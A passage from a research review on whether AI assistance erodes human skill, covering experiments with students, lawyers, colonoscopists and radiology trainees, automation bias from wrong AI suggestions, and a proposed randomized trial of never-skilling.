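Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known school experiment, with about a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some without AI. By Fan's account, the plain chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48 percent, but its users scored 17 percent lower than the group without AI on a later exam that everyone took without AI. The hint version raised practice scores by 127 percent, and its users did not score detectably lower on the exam.

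The hints therefore seem to have prevented the harm, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that this doesn't mean they improved learning. The students given hints more than doubled their practice scores but learned only about as much as they would have without AI. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both groups with chatbots were well ahead.

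Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar reversal in adults after only ten to fifteen minutes. They ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading. In the larger fractions experiment, people solved eleven problems with or without an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups three more problems. The AI group solved 71 percent of these, and the group without AI solved 77 percent. The gap was much wider in an earlier experiment (57 versus 74 percent), but the researchers had screened participants on problems that the AI group could solve with help, which probably left weaker people in that group.

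The loss was greatest among the 61 percent of AI users who mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, almost the same as people without AI. The groups had done about equally well on a short test at the start, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main result.

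Liu and colleagues think that instant answers make people less willing to persist. In the earlier experiment, people who had used AI skipped significantly more of the final problems, but in the larger one the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Participants received the same pay whatever they answered, so some may have stopped trying. Because people don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes, the results are better evidence of lost practice and effort than of deskilling.

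An experiment with management consultants found no sign that they learned data science by using ChatGPT for it. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, had 573 consultants attempt data science tasks outside their usual skills. Those given ChatGPT and some training in its use did better on three tasks than those without, though not as well as data scientists. Without the tool, they were no better at answering technical questions. Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while it is worn. An employer could easily mistake such a consultant for someone who had learned data science.

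### When AI explains the work

Other trials found that AI helped people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use AI. Everyone took a test without AI immediately afterwards, and the students who had been allowed to use it scored 0.28 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. A week later, they still scored 0.21 standard deviations higher and wrote somewhat better essays without AI, although either of these later differences could more easily be due to chance than the first.

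Some students broke the rules during the first test. When Contractor and Reyes left out those who admitted it, the immediate gain fell to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules during the test a week later, so cheating during that test cannot explain the advantage that remained.

These students wrote less and read more than the others. They understood the topic without producing every sentence themselves, which counts against a strict version of premise 1. But the AI users who had AI do the writing, about one in eleven, handed in highly rated essays on the first day and had no advantage a week later. Most of the other AI users had asked the AI to explain concepts.

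Contractor and Reyes also pooled the results of 14 other studies and found an average gain in test scores of 0.19 standard deviations, whereas the studies of the Turkish students and the Python programmers would probably lead readers to expect a loss. But the average is a poor guide to ordinary AI use because it includes tutors that researchers designed to teach. In university physics, for example, Kestin and colleagues found that such a tutor produced larger immediate gains than classes in which students worked actively on problems. In another trial that Fan describes, 968 people practised responding with empathy and improved by almost a full standard deviation on most measures. They did the task themselves while an AI judged their attempts and advised them, much as Cline's senior lawyer does.

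The instructions may explain much of the difference between the trials. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, entered them in a lottery that rewarded good test scores, and gave both groups the same amount of time. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could. A junior employee with a deadline is in a position closer to the programmers', and she may learn little from an assistant that could teach her if her manager mainly wants the work done.

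In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) tested 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms on their own work over three months, and measured their judgement directly. They randomly assigned the lawyers to work with or without an AI drafting assistant. Independent lawyers then rated the work without knowing who had used AI. Drafts written with AI were rated 0.34 standard deviations higher after ten days and 0.38 higher after ninety, and junior lawyers gained most.

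At the end of the three months, all the lawyers reviewed and corrected a patent draft without AI. Senior lawyers who had used the assistant scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who had not. Juniors (those with less than seven years' experience) showed no average gain, and their scores spread out in both directions. Autor and colleagues suggest that people may need a foundation of expertise before they can turn AI assistance into lasting skill.

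That would weaken the expert pipeline, because the people who most need to learn would learn least. But the evidence is thin. Only 24 juniors took the unaided test, and only seven of them had been working without AI, so the study could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports that only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed everything. Google paid for the study, supplied the assistant and employs six of the seven researchers. The juniors did not get worse on average, so the result is not evidence of deskilling. It suggests never-skilling only if juniors normally improve noticeably in three months.

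In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported Autor's warning that young professionals "need to beware of the illusion of competence". The programmers in two of the experiments were less prone to this illusion. Shen and Tamkin's AI users reported learning less than those without AI, and Balepur's agent users rated their own understanding lower, though they still preferred the agent. Supervisors may be easier to mislead because the drafts they see really have improved.

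### From one session to several years

Most of these experiments gave people AI for less than an hour and tested them the same day. The Dreyfus stages take years, and ChatGPT came out only in late 2022, so few people can yet have gone from beginner to expert using such a tool throughout. Companies that run AI assistants have records of millions of conversations but do not see what their users can do unaided. Fan found no study of any meaningful scale that connects people's use of a general-purpose assistant to their later unaided skill.

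The studies closest to this question mostly found that students who used AI did worse on later tests. Barcaui (2025) gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied. According to Fan, those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. Strömberg and colleagues (2026) used records of 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), students' homework scores rose after they took up AI, but their closed-book exam scores fell, and they did worse on entrance exams in the longer run. AI use was not randomly assigned in this study, so other differences between users and non-users may explain part of the loss. Contractor and Reyes add that the loss fell mainly on the students who finished their homework fastest. AI users did just as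 well in exams as other students if they spent as long on their homework.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers nearly three years of data from a commercial learning platform after ChatGPT's release. Students began to spend less time on mathematics problems that AI can easily solve. According to Fan's summary, their later scores fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. This looks like a mixture of less learning and more cheating, though unsupervised tests alone would have shown an improvement.

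Only *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows people towards an elite level. It tracks 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, signs of reliance on AI in their practice were associated with slower growth in skill. This association did not appear among users on the rosters of two major international contests. Among the newcomers who reached the university contest, those whose practice had shifted most towards apparent reliance on AI tended to do better when AI was not allowed.

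Top programmers may know how to learn from AI, or the contests may have filtered out everyone who had let it replace their practice. If filtering is the explanation, a profession could still produce good experts, though perhaps fewer, as long as it tested them without AI. The study cannot settle which explanation is right, because its estimates of AI use come from patterns in people's practice records, and the website does not stop anyone from using AI to raise their rating.

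Most workplace evidence about novices is still self-reported. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) asked software developers how their work differs with and without AI. With AI, they said they read less documentation, stepped through code less to trace faults, talked less with colleagues about problems, and got less feedback on their code. They also said they lost track more often of what their code was supposed to do. They reported finding and fixing bugs about as much as before. That is a little reassuring given how badly the AI users in Shen and Tamkin's study did on debugging, but developers can keep fixing bugs while an AI does the diagnosis.

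For *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception*, Abou Khamis, Assal and Matrawy (2026) interviewed 14 system administrators and other IT professionals with 2 to 15 years of experience. Beginners in this job have traditionally learned by making routine fixes and working out why something failed. The interviewees now gave much of the scripting and troubleshooting to AI, but said that checking the results still took expertise. One worried about colleagues without "the fundamental understanding to tell if that answer is right or wrong".

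Several of them also compared AI to having a teacher at their side, and one non-programmer had used it to build software in several languages. Some said that interns in their organizations seemed not to understand basic concepts. These are only perceptions, since the researchers did not test any interns or compare them with earlier ones, and experienced staff complained about beginners' grasp of the basics long before AI existed.

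## Can medical trainees diagnose unaided after training with AI?

Complaints that interns don't know the basics would be more convincing if the interns had been tested. Such testing is easier in medicine than in most occupations, because hospitals have used AI to read images for several years and a laboratory test on the tissue often shows whether a diagnosis was right. Most medical studies of AI measure how well people do while using it, not their unaided skill. Among the few studies that switched the AI off, one found that experienced doctors had got worse and two found no decline. Short experiments on students and junior doctors have found anything from no effect to a clear gain. No one appears to have followed trainees who used AI from their first cases through to independent practice.

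### Experienced doctors in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video as the camera moves.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, measured how often doctors found adenomas at four Polish clinics that began using AI software in late 2021. The clinics then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. They found an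 adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before the software arrived and in 22.4 percent of 648 unaided examinations afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study found the fall by comparing two periods, and it had no clinics without AI for comparison. Anything else that changed between the autumn of 2021 and the following winter could therefore have caused the fall. Some reviews wrongly call the study a randomized trial. The clinics were taking part in one, which assigned examinations to days with or without AI, but the fall does not come from that comparison.

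Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity for patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The detection rate may have fallen because the new patients had fewer adenomas, or because busier doctors hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which would have helped to check whether they hurried. After adjusting for the patients' age and sex, they still found a fall. More of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas, so that difference should have raised the detection rate. But the reason for the examination was missing for more than a third of patients.

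The results on days with AI are a further reason for doubt. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, this kind of software raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Yet the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations with the software on, a lower rate than before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues infer that the doctors had lost skill and that the AI only partly made up for it. They add that earlier trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose skills it had already weakened. Both explanations are possible, but a change in the patients would also lower detection, with or without AI.

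Chance may also have played a part. People who do unusually well in one period tend to do less well in the next, and the biggest falls were at the two clinics that had started highest. The five women doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the fourteen men's fell only from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

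If the fall is real, forgetting probably isn't the cause, because three months is a very short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less focused and feel less responsible when it is off, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using it. That would be a lapse of attention, closer to the wandering thoughts of Casner's pilots than to a loss of knowledge. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and put the effort into other things, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel, but they offer no measurements showing that the Polish doctors did this. In a reply to these and other critics, Budzyń and two co-authors described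 their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for proper trials.

### Norway and Japan

The closest thing to a replication is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study and seven had done between 100 and 1,000, so it included some people who were still learning. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

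| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, and neither group was detectably worse after losing it. The less experienced group seems to have kept part of its gain, but this nearly disappears in an analysis that adjusts for which doctors did the examinations, since doctors who had found many polyps all along did most of the examinations in the last phase.

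Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in design that might reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The habit of waiting for the software to mark something might fade once doctors permanently stop using it. That would be reassuring about lasting deskilling but less so about safety, because doctors whose AI breaks down are in the same position as the Polish doctors.

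The Norwegian trial could also have missed a loss of skill. It did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, and small growths may account for much of what the Polish doctors missed, since they found as many advanced adenomas as before. The trial's results for experienced doctors are also compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two.

The less experienced doctors' results are harder to interpret. On average, these doctors were about 17 months further into the study in the last phase than in the first, and they might have been expected to improve in that time anyway. Without a comparison group that never had AI, the trial can't show whether AI slowed their improvement. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. All seven had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began, so they aren't the beginners that the never-skilling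 argument is about.

A Japanese hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms and followed its doctors for three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, describes the results of this study by Okumura and colleagues. Doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25 percent improved even in the rooms without AI, and the others neither improved nor declined. The hospital had no beginners in the study, and some of the researchers had developed the software. Three years of practice could explain the improvement without any help from AI, as Pedersen and colleagues note. (The editorial also says that the Polish fall was largest among less experienced doctors, which is wrong, since all 19 were experienced.)

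In the same Japanese data, doctors found large adenomas more often without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal, suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. If so, the adenoma detection rate is a doubtful measure of skill, because a doctor can raise it by finding more tiny adenomas while missing large ones and cancers.

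Sánchez (2026) reviewed the research on AI and diagnosis in *Augmentation or erosion?* and classed the Polish finding as a signal from a single study rather than a demonstrated effect. That seems right, and the Norwegian results, which the review did not include, weaken the case for a lasting loss. It remains quite possible that doctors who normally have AI perform worse on days without it.

### Students reading chest scans

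Evidence about experts can't settle whether AI keeps people from learning a skill in the first place. The largest experiments on that question come from a teaching hospital in China. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, recruited 336 master's students in medical sciences who had never learned to read scans. The students heard a one-hour lecture, then attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases of possible lung cancer. For half of them, the instructor showed scans on which an AI had outlined the suspicious nodule, listed its measurements and estimated the probability of cancer. The other half learned from similar information without AI.

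Each student then judged 30 new scans, 15 of which showed cancer. Laboratory tests had confirmed the cancers, and the benign nodules had not changed significantly in three years. Half of the students in each group had the AI's help with these scans.

| Teaching | Test | Correct diagnoses | Share of cancers caught, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unaided | 68% | – |
| With AI | Unaided | 71% | 5 points lower |
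| Ordinary | With AI | 75% | 9 points lower |
| With AI | With AI | 81% | 5 points higher |

Only the first two rows measure what students could do by themselves, and they differ by three percentage points, or about one more correct scan out of 30. The 81 percent does not measure unaided skill, because students could do well by following the AI, which got 83 percent of these scans right on its own.

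The small gain in accuracy may have come with a decline in the share of cancers students caught. Unaided students caught about 79 percent of the cancers without AI-annotated teaching and about five percentage points fewer with it. Their overall accuracy still rose because they raised fewer false alarms. Perhaps the AI's probabilities made them more reluctant to call a nodule cancer. The difference in missed cancers is borderline statistically significant. But missing a cancer is usually much worse than ordering an unnecessary test, and a teacher who looked only at overall accuracy would not have noticed the possible decline.

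He and colleagues then ran a second experiment with 240 other students. One group judged all 30 scans unaided. A second had the AI for only the first 15. A third had no AI during the test but had seen the AI's outlines and probabilities, without the measurements, in the workshop. On the last 15 scans, which everyone judged unaided, the first group got 78 percent right, the second 88 percent and the third 82 percent. Compared with the first group, the second also caught ten percentage points more of the cancers. The third caught four points more, though that could be chance, so the worrying result from the first experiment did not recur.

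A ten-point gain from fifteen scans is large, and it counts against the idea that help during practice prevents learning. The students probably improved because the AI gave them something close to an answer key. It was right about five times in six, and students could compare its outline and probability with the nodule to learn what a probable cancer looks like. The comparison group apparently practised without feedback. So this shows that trainees can learn more with AI than from unsupervised practice, which is a lower standard than matching a radiologist who goes through their mistakes. The experiment covered 30 scans, and He and colleagues say the longer-run effects are uncertain.

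He and colleagues also simulated second opinions by using the students' answers to form panels of three that decided by majority. Second opinions help most when people make different mistakes. Panels of students from the AI-annotated workshop, working unaided, were right 73 percent of the time, seven percentage points less often than if their errors had been independent. For ordinary teaching the shortfall was six points. The difference is very small, but it points to a risk that tests of individuals would miss. If a whole profession learned from the same AI, its members might share the AI's blind spots, and asking a colleague would then be a weaker check. In the second experiment, students who practised with the AI had a smaller shortfall than the comparison group.

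### Smaller studies of residents and students

Two smaller experiments found no benefit from practising with AI. In *Learning from the machine*, eight radiology residents (qualified doctors training in the specialty) checked 500 chest X-rays for five kinds of abnormality. For the middle 200, half of the residents had AI as a second reader and the other half read alone. With AI, the residents found 53 percent of the abnormalities, compared with 43 percent without it. On the last 150, which everyone read without AI, the two groups found 44 and 46 percent, and both had an overall accuracy of 80 percent.

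The residents who never had AI hardly improved either. Both groups began at about 43 percent, and reading 200 more X-rays seems to have taught neither much. AI did poorly as a teacher here, but this isn't evidence of never-skilling, because the AI users didn't miss any learning that the others got. The result also suggests that practice alone may not be enough. Premise 1 of the pipeline argument is that people learn by doing the work, but these residents did the work without learning anything measurable, perhaps because nobody told them which readings were wrong.

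Dao, Harmouch and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Chest X-Ray Disease Prediction System*, tested 32 medical students in Montreal. Half could use an AI called Chester on a practice exam of 15 X-rays, and then everyone took a final exam without it. The AI group scored 76.7 percent on the final and the others 78.3 percent, a difference well within chance. Chester got only 60 percent of the practice cases right, and both groups received the correct answers with explanations right after the practice exam, which probably taught them more than the AI could. Of the students who had Chester, 93 percent said they formed their own answer before checking it. The results might differ for trainees who rely on a much more accurate AI without first forming their own answer.

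In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight Italian residents scored the severity of lung damage on X-rays of COVID-19 patients. They scored 50 without AI, 50 with AI available at the press of a button, and 50 with its scores always on the screen. They made smaller errors and agreed with each other more when they had AI, and when it was optional they asked for it in 70 percent of cases. But they never took a test without AI after using it, so the experiment could not answer the question in the paper's title, whether using AI had improved or weakened their own skills.

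The same problem affects larger and better trials. In ENDOAID-TRAIN, a randomized trial in Hong Kong, doctors who had done fewer than 500 colonoscopies found adenomas in 57.5 percent of patients with AI and 44.5 percent without it. This shows that AI benefits trainees' patients, but not whether it improves trainees' skill. The researchers randomly assigned patients rather than doctors. They compared what trainees found with the software on and off during the same period, and had no group of trainees who learned without it. To measure the effect on skill, they would have had to switch the software off afterwards and compare the trainees with doctors who had trained without it.

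*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, an October 2026 meta-analysis of five randomized trials with 3,158 patients, also found higher detection with AI. It lists the effect of training with AI on later unaided performance as the priority question for future research, so the best trials on trainees have not yet answered it.

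### The case for never-skilling

Medical journals have nevertheless published several warnings. The 2025 article by Abdulnour and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* defined deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling. It also proposed a supervision method called DEFT-AI, according to Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees*. In October 2025 Berzin raised the same three dangers in *The Lancet*. A 2026 article in *Nature Medicine* by a large international group, including Nan Liu, dealt only with never-skilling.

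The argument is that an AI that supplies the diagnosis lets students skip the kind of practice junior lawyers get from drafting and being corrected. According to Developments Today's *Why the warning is gaining urgency*, the *Nature Medicine* group worries most about heavy dependence in the earliest stages of training, because it could stop students from ever forming the foundations of clinical reasoning. A senior doctor who relies too much on AI still has those foundations to fall back on. The news service of JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, reports that Liu's group proposes three routes to never-skilling, one of which is failing to acquire competence when AI provides the answers.

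This reasoning is sensible, but little medical evidence supports it. Berzin's article, in the extracts that Pakenham-Walsh (2025) posted to a health information forum, cites signs of lost skill in reading electrocardiograms and X-rays, as well as the Polish colonoscopy study. The doctors in that study had decades of experience, so even if its result is sound, it can't show that beginners fail to learn. Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, summarises the *Nature Medicine* paper and calls never-skilling "a risk model and research agenda, not a proven phenomenon". A review by Natali (2025) likewise found no systematic evidence on how, when and for whom AI causes deskilling in health care.

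The lack of evidence isn't very reassuring, because students who entered medical school when ChatGPT was new may well still be in training. In experiments in other fields, people who let AI do the work usually learned less, and medical students probably aren't immune to something that affects programmers and schoolchildren. But most of the medical experiments that switched the AI off at the end involve reading images, while the never-skilling papers are mainly about reasoning from a patient's history, symptoms and test results, so He and colleagues' results may not carry over to a student who types a history into a chatbot and copies down the list of diagnoses.

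### AI as teacher and AI as answer-giver

Much of the apparent disagreement can be explained by what trainees do before the AI's answer appears, which can affect whether the program helps them learn or lets them avoid learning. In He and colleagues' workshops, a human instructor explained the annotated cases, and the AI's markings worked like the labels in a good textbook. In Dao's experiment, nearly every student answered first and used the AI as a check. On a busy ward, the AI's answer may well appear first, because a hospital that bought the software to save time or catch more disease has no reason to hold it back.

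The kind of answer the AI gives probably matters as well. An outline around a nodule shows a student where to look, and she can then see the ragged edge. A chatbot's list of diagnoses gives her the result of the reasoning without making her do any of it. He et al. similarly contrast the AI in their study with chatbots whose output people can copy and paste, and think that having to form one's own diagnosis is probably necessary for learning. Their students did think for themselves to some extent. Those who had learned without the AI went against its prediction 23 percent of the time even when it was right.

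Trials of AI designed as a tutor give this reading some support. *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths* (Che, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) pooled 12 randomized trials with 546 medical students, nursing students and doctors who trained on simulators. In several trials, AI watched trainees perform a procedure and told them what to correct. Trainees with AI did about half a standard deviation better on surgical and other invasive procedures. For diagnosis and assessment, the difference was not statistically significant. Che and colleagues read this as no advantage, but the average gain in those trials was probably larger than for procedures, and results varied so much between trials that this gain could still be due to chance. Some comparison groups had one-to-one teaching from an expert, while others had written instructions or studied alone,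 so part of the benefit may come from having any feedback at all.

*Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 12 residents learned to read breast ultrasound. Those who studied with diagnostic software then scored 52 out of 100, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. In a larger, 18-month trial, residents who had either AI-assisted training or extra specialist teaching diagnosed thyroid nodules more accurately than those with conventional training. These results are encouraging for teaching with AI, but they are evidence of learning only if the residents took the tests without the software.

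Students who learn from AI can also learn its mistakes. Software that is right 83 percent of the time teaches the wrong lesson on about one scan in six, and a beginner has little way to tell which. This could cause mis-skilling even in a student who works hard on every case. Sánchez reports that wrong AI advice misled even qualified doctors who had training in how AI works, so beginners probably wouldn't recognize it either. Confirmed diagnoses are safer feedback where a hospital has them.

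### A trial that would decide it

To find out whether AI causes never-skilling, researchers would need to randomly assign the trainees themselves, at the start of their training, and test them unaided at the end. Radiology would suit such a trial, because hospitals keep large archives of scans with confirmed diagnoses. Four groups would separate the main explanations:

| Group | What the resident sees on each training case |
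|---|---|
| 1 | No AI, with the usual supervision |
| 2 | The AI's findings at once, with the usual supervision |
| 3 | The AI's findings only after recording a diagnosis |
| 4 | No AI, but the confirmed diagnosis after recording her own |

If group 2 ended up less skilled than group 1, that would be evidence of never-skilling. Comparing groups 2 and 3 would show whether making residents answer first is enough to prevent this. Group 4 matters because the Chinese students may have gained simply from feedback. If groups 3 and 4 did equally well, a hospital could get the same benefit from its own records without AI.

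The trial should give each group the same number of training hours rather than the same number of scans. AI might help people learn partly by letting them see more cases in the time available, and equalising the number of cases would remove that advantage. Training should last at least two years, with tests every six months and another some months after training ends.

Everyone would take the tests with the AI off. The cases should include rare diseases and scans that the software is known to get wrong, where a human overseer would be most useful. Researchers should report missed disease and false alarms separately, because the overall accuracy figure in He and colleagues' study hid a possible rise in missed cancers. A second test could give residents the AI's reports with planted errors. Someone might read scans poorly alone and still be good at spotting a bad report. If so, the loss of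 unaided skill would matter less for oversight than the pipeline argument implies.

The main practical obstacle is recruiting enough residents. Researchers would need about 64 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, and about 175 per group to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. A study with four groups would therefore need between 250 and 700 residents. It would need more if the researchers assigned whole hospitals, which they might have to do to stop residents from borrowing each other's software. They should also say in advance how large a difference would matter. In a study of eight residents, a finding of "no significant difference" is compatible with quite a serious loss of skill.

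Residents who fell behind should then practice without AI for several months. If they caught up quickly, AI would only have delayed their training, which costs money but can be fixed. If they stayed behind, the damage would be much harder to repair, and hospitals would have good reason to restrict AI in the first years of training. Patients need not be harmed in any group as long as a qualified radiologist checks every report.

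A simpler trial would be enough for experienced doctors. Clinics could introduce the software in a random order, and comparing them with clinics still waiting for it would help separate its effect from that of events such as Poland's suspended screening. Budzyń and colleagues have asked for randomized crossover trials, in which the same doctors work with and without AI in different periods. Either kind of trial will become harder to run as AI spreads, because each needs hospitals that still train or employ doctors without it.

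## How much expertise does it take to catch an AI's mistakes?

Researchers have planted errors in AI advice and tested whether people with different amounts of experience notice them. The results bear on premise 4 of the pipeline argument, that AI will still need skilled human oversight. If a careful beginner could catch an AI's mistakes as well as an expert, a shortage of experts would matter much less. In these experiments, experience usually gave people some protection against wrong advice, though often not complete protection. Sometimes fairly short specialist training seems to have been enough to provide some protection. Nearly all of this evidence comes from medical diagnosis.

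### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI had suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

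| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were right, so a hospital with a reliable AI might see little reason to pay for experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the beginners, but they still got over half of the images wrong.

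Sánchez warns against applying these figures directly to hospitals, because the AI was simulated and wrong unusually often. It isn't obvious which way this skews the results. Radiologists who see that many bad suggestions have good reason to become suspicious, and they might defer even more to a product that is nearly always right. Every image also came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of the twelve the radiologists would have rated correctly without one.

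Very experienced readers did better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain, on scans where the AI sometimes marked one that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The moderately experienced went from 18 to 14, and the very experienced stayed at 19. This is encouraging, but the nine readers were split into three groups, so the result comes from only a handful of experts.

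False alarms may also be easier to catch than missed cancers, because they give the reader a particular spot to examine. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers' median detection rate for cancers fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI had missed them. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Some of these mistakes may therefore come from not looking at the cancer, in which case knowing what a cancer looks like would be little help.

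*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compared early-stage radiology residents with advanced residents who had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Misleading AI estimates nearly halved the early residents' accuracy on cancers, while the advanced residents did about as well as before. Rotations usually last weeks or months, so learning to resist misleading estimates may not take decades, although the advanced residents also had more general training. The early residents also lacked basic skill, since they put only 44 percent of the cancers in the right BI-RADS category even with correct AI estimates.

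### Lay people, students and trained doctors

Lay people seem to be the easiest to mislead. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study in which Xu, Ghassemi and colleagues tested members of the public and primary care clinicians on images of skin disease. AI made the lay people more accurate overall, mainly because they deferred to a model that was usually right. They trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. The clinicians were more likely to recognise wrong advice, and did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation.

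Xu thinks clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and compare the AI's answer with it, whereas lay people use the AI's explanation to form an opinion. This would explain why the same text can mislead lay people but not clinicians. It also fits the study's finding that the people who deferred most to the AI did worst without it. That finding links unaided skill to oversight more directly than most research on training does.

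The comparison between the two groups is imperfect because the lay people only decided whether a mole was cancerous, while the clinicians had the harder task of listing the diseases an image might show. Still, the clinicians were not skin specialists, so broad medical training can apparently help a person check a specialist AI.

Medical students who haven't begun clinical work may not have enough training to catch an AI's mistakes. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 of them to answer questions with correct AI explanations, plausible but misleading ones, or none. The misleading explanations significantly lowered their accuracy, and the correct ones didn't significantly raise it. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) report in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial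 intelligence* that the test had 25 multiple-choice cases and that misled students tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong. This matters for hospitals that expect juniors to ask for help when they are unsure, because a misled student may not feel unsure.

Doctors who have been taught about AI can still be misled by its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors chose the correct leading diagnosis 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for doctors whose recommendations had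 no planted errors.

That average includes three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the misled doctors were still right about 62 percent of the time on the three cases where their advice was wrong, nearly 30 percentage points less often than the other group. Some of that gap may come from the lack of good advice rather than the harm done by bad advice, since the trial compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no AI.

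The trial also had no comparison group of doctors who had not taken the course, so the course may have helped somewhat. In the experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students classified tissue samples for an invented disease, and warnings reduced how much of an AI's bias they picked up. Such warnings are easy to give and probably worth giving. But a person who knows that an AI makes mistakes usually still has to know something about the subject to tell which answers are wrong.

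### What a reviewer's flags are worth

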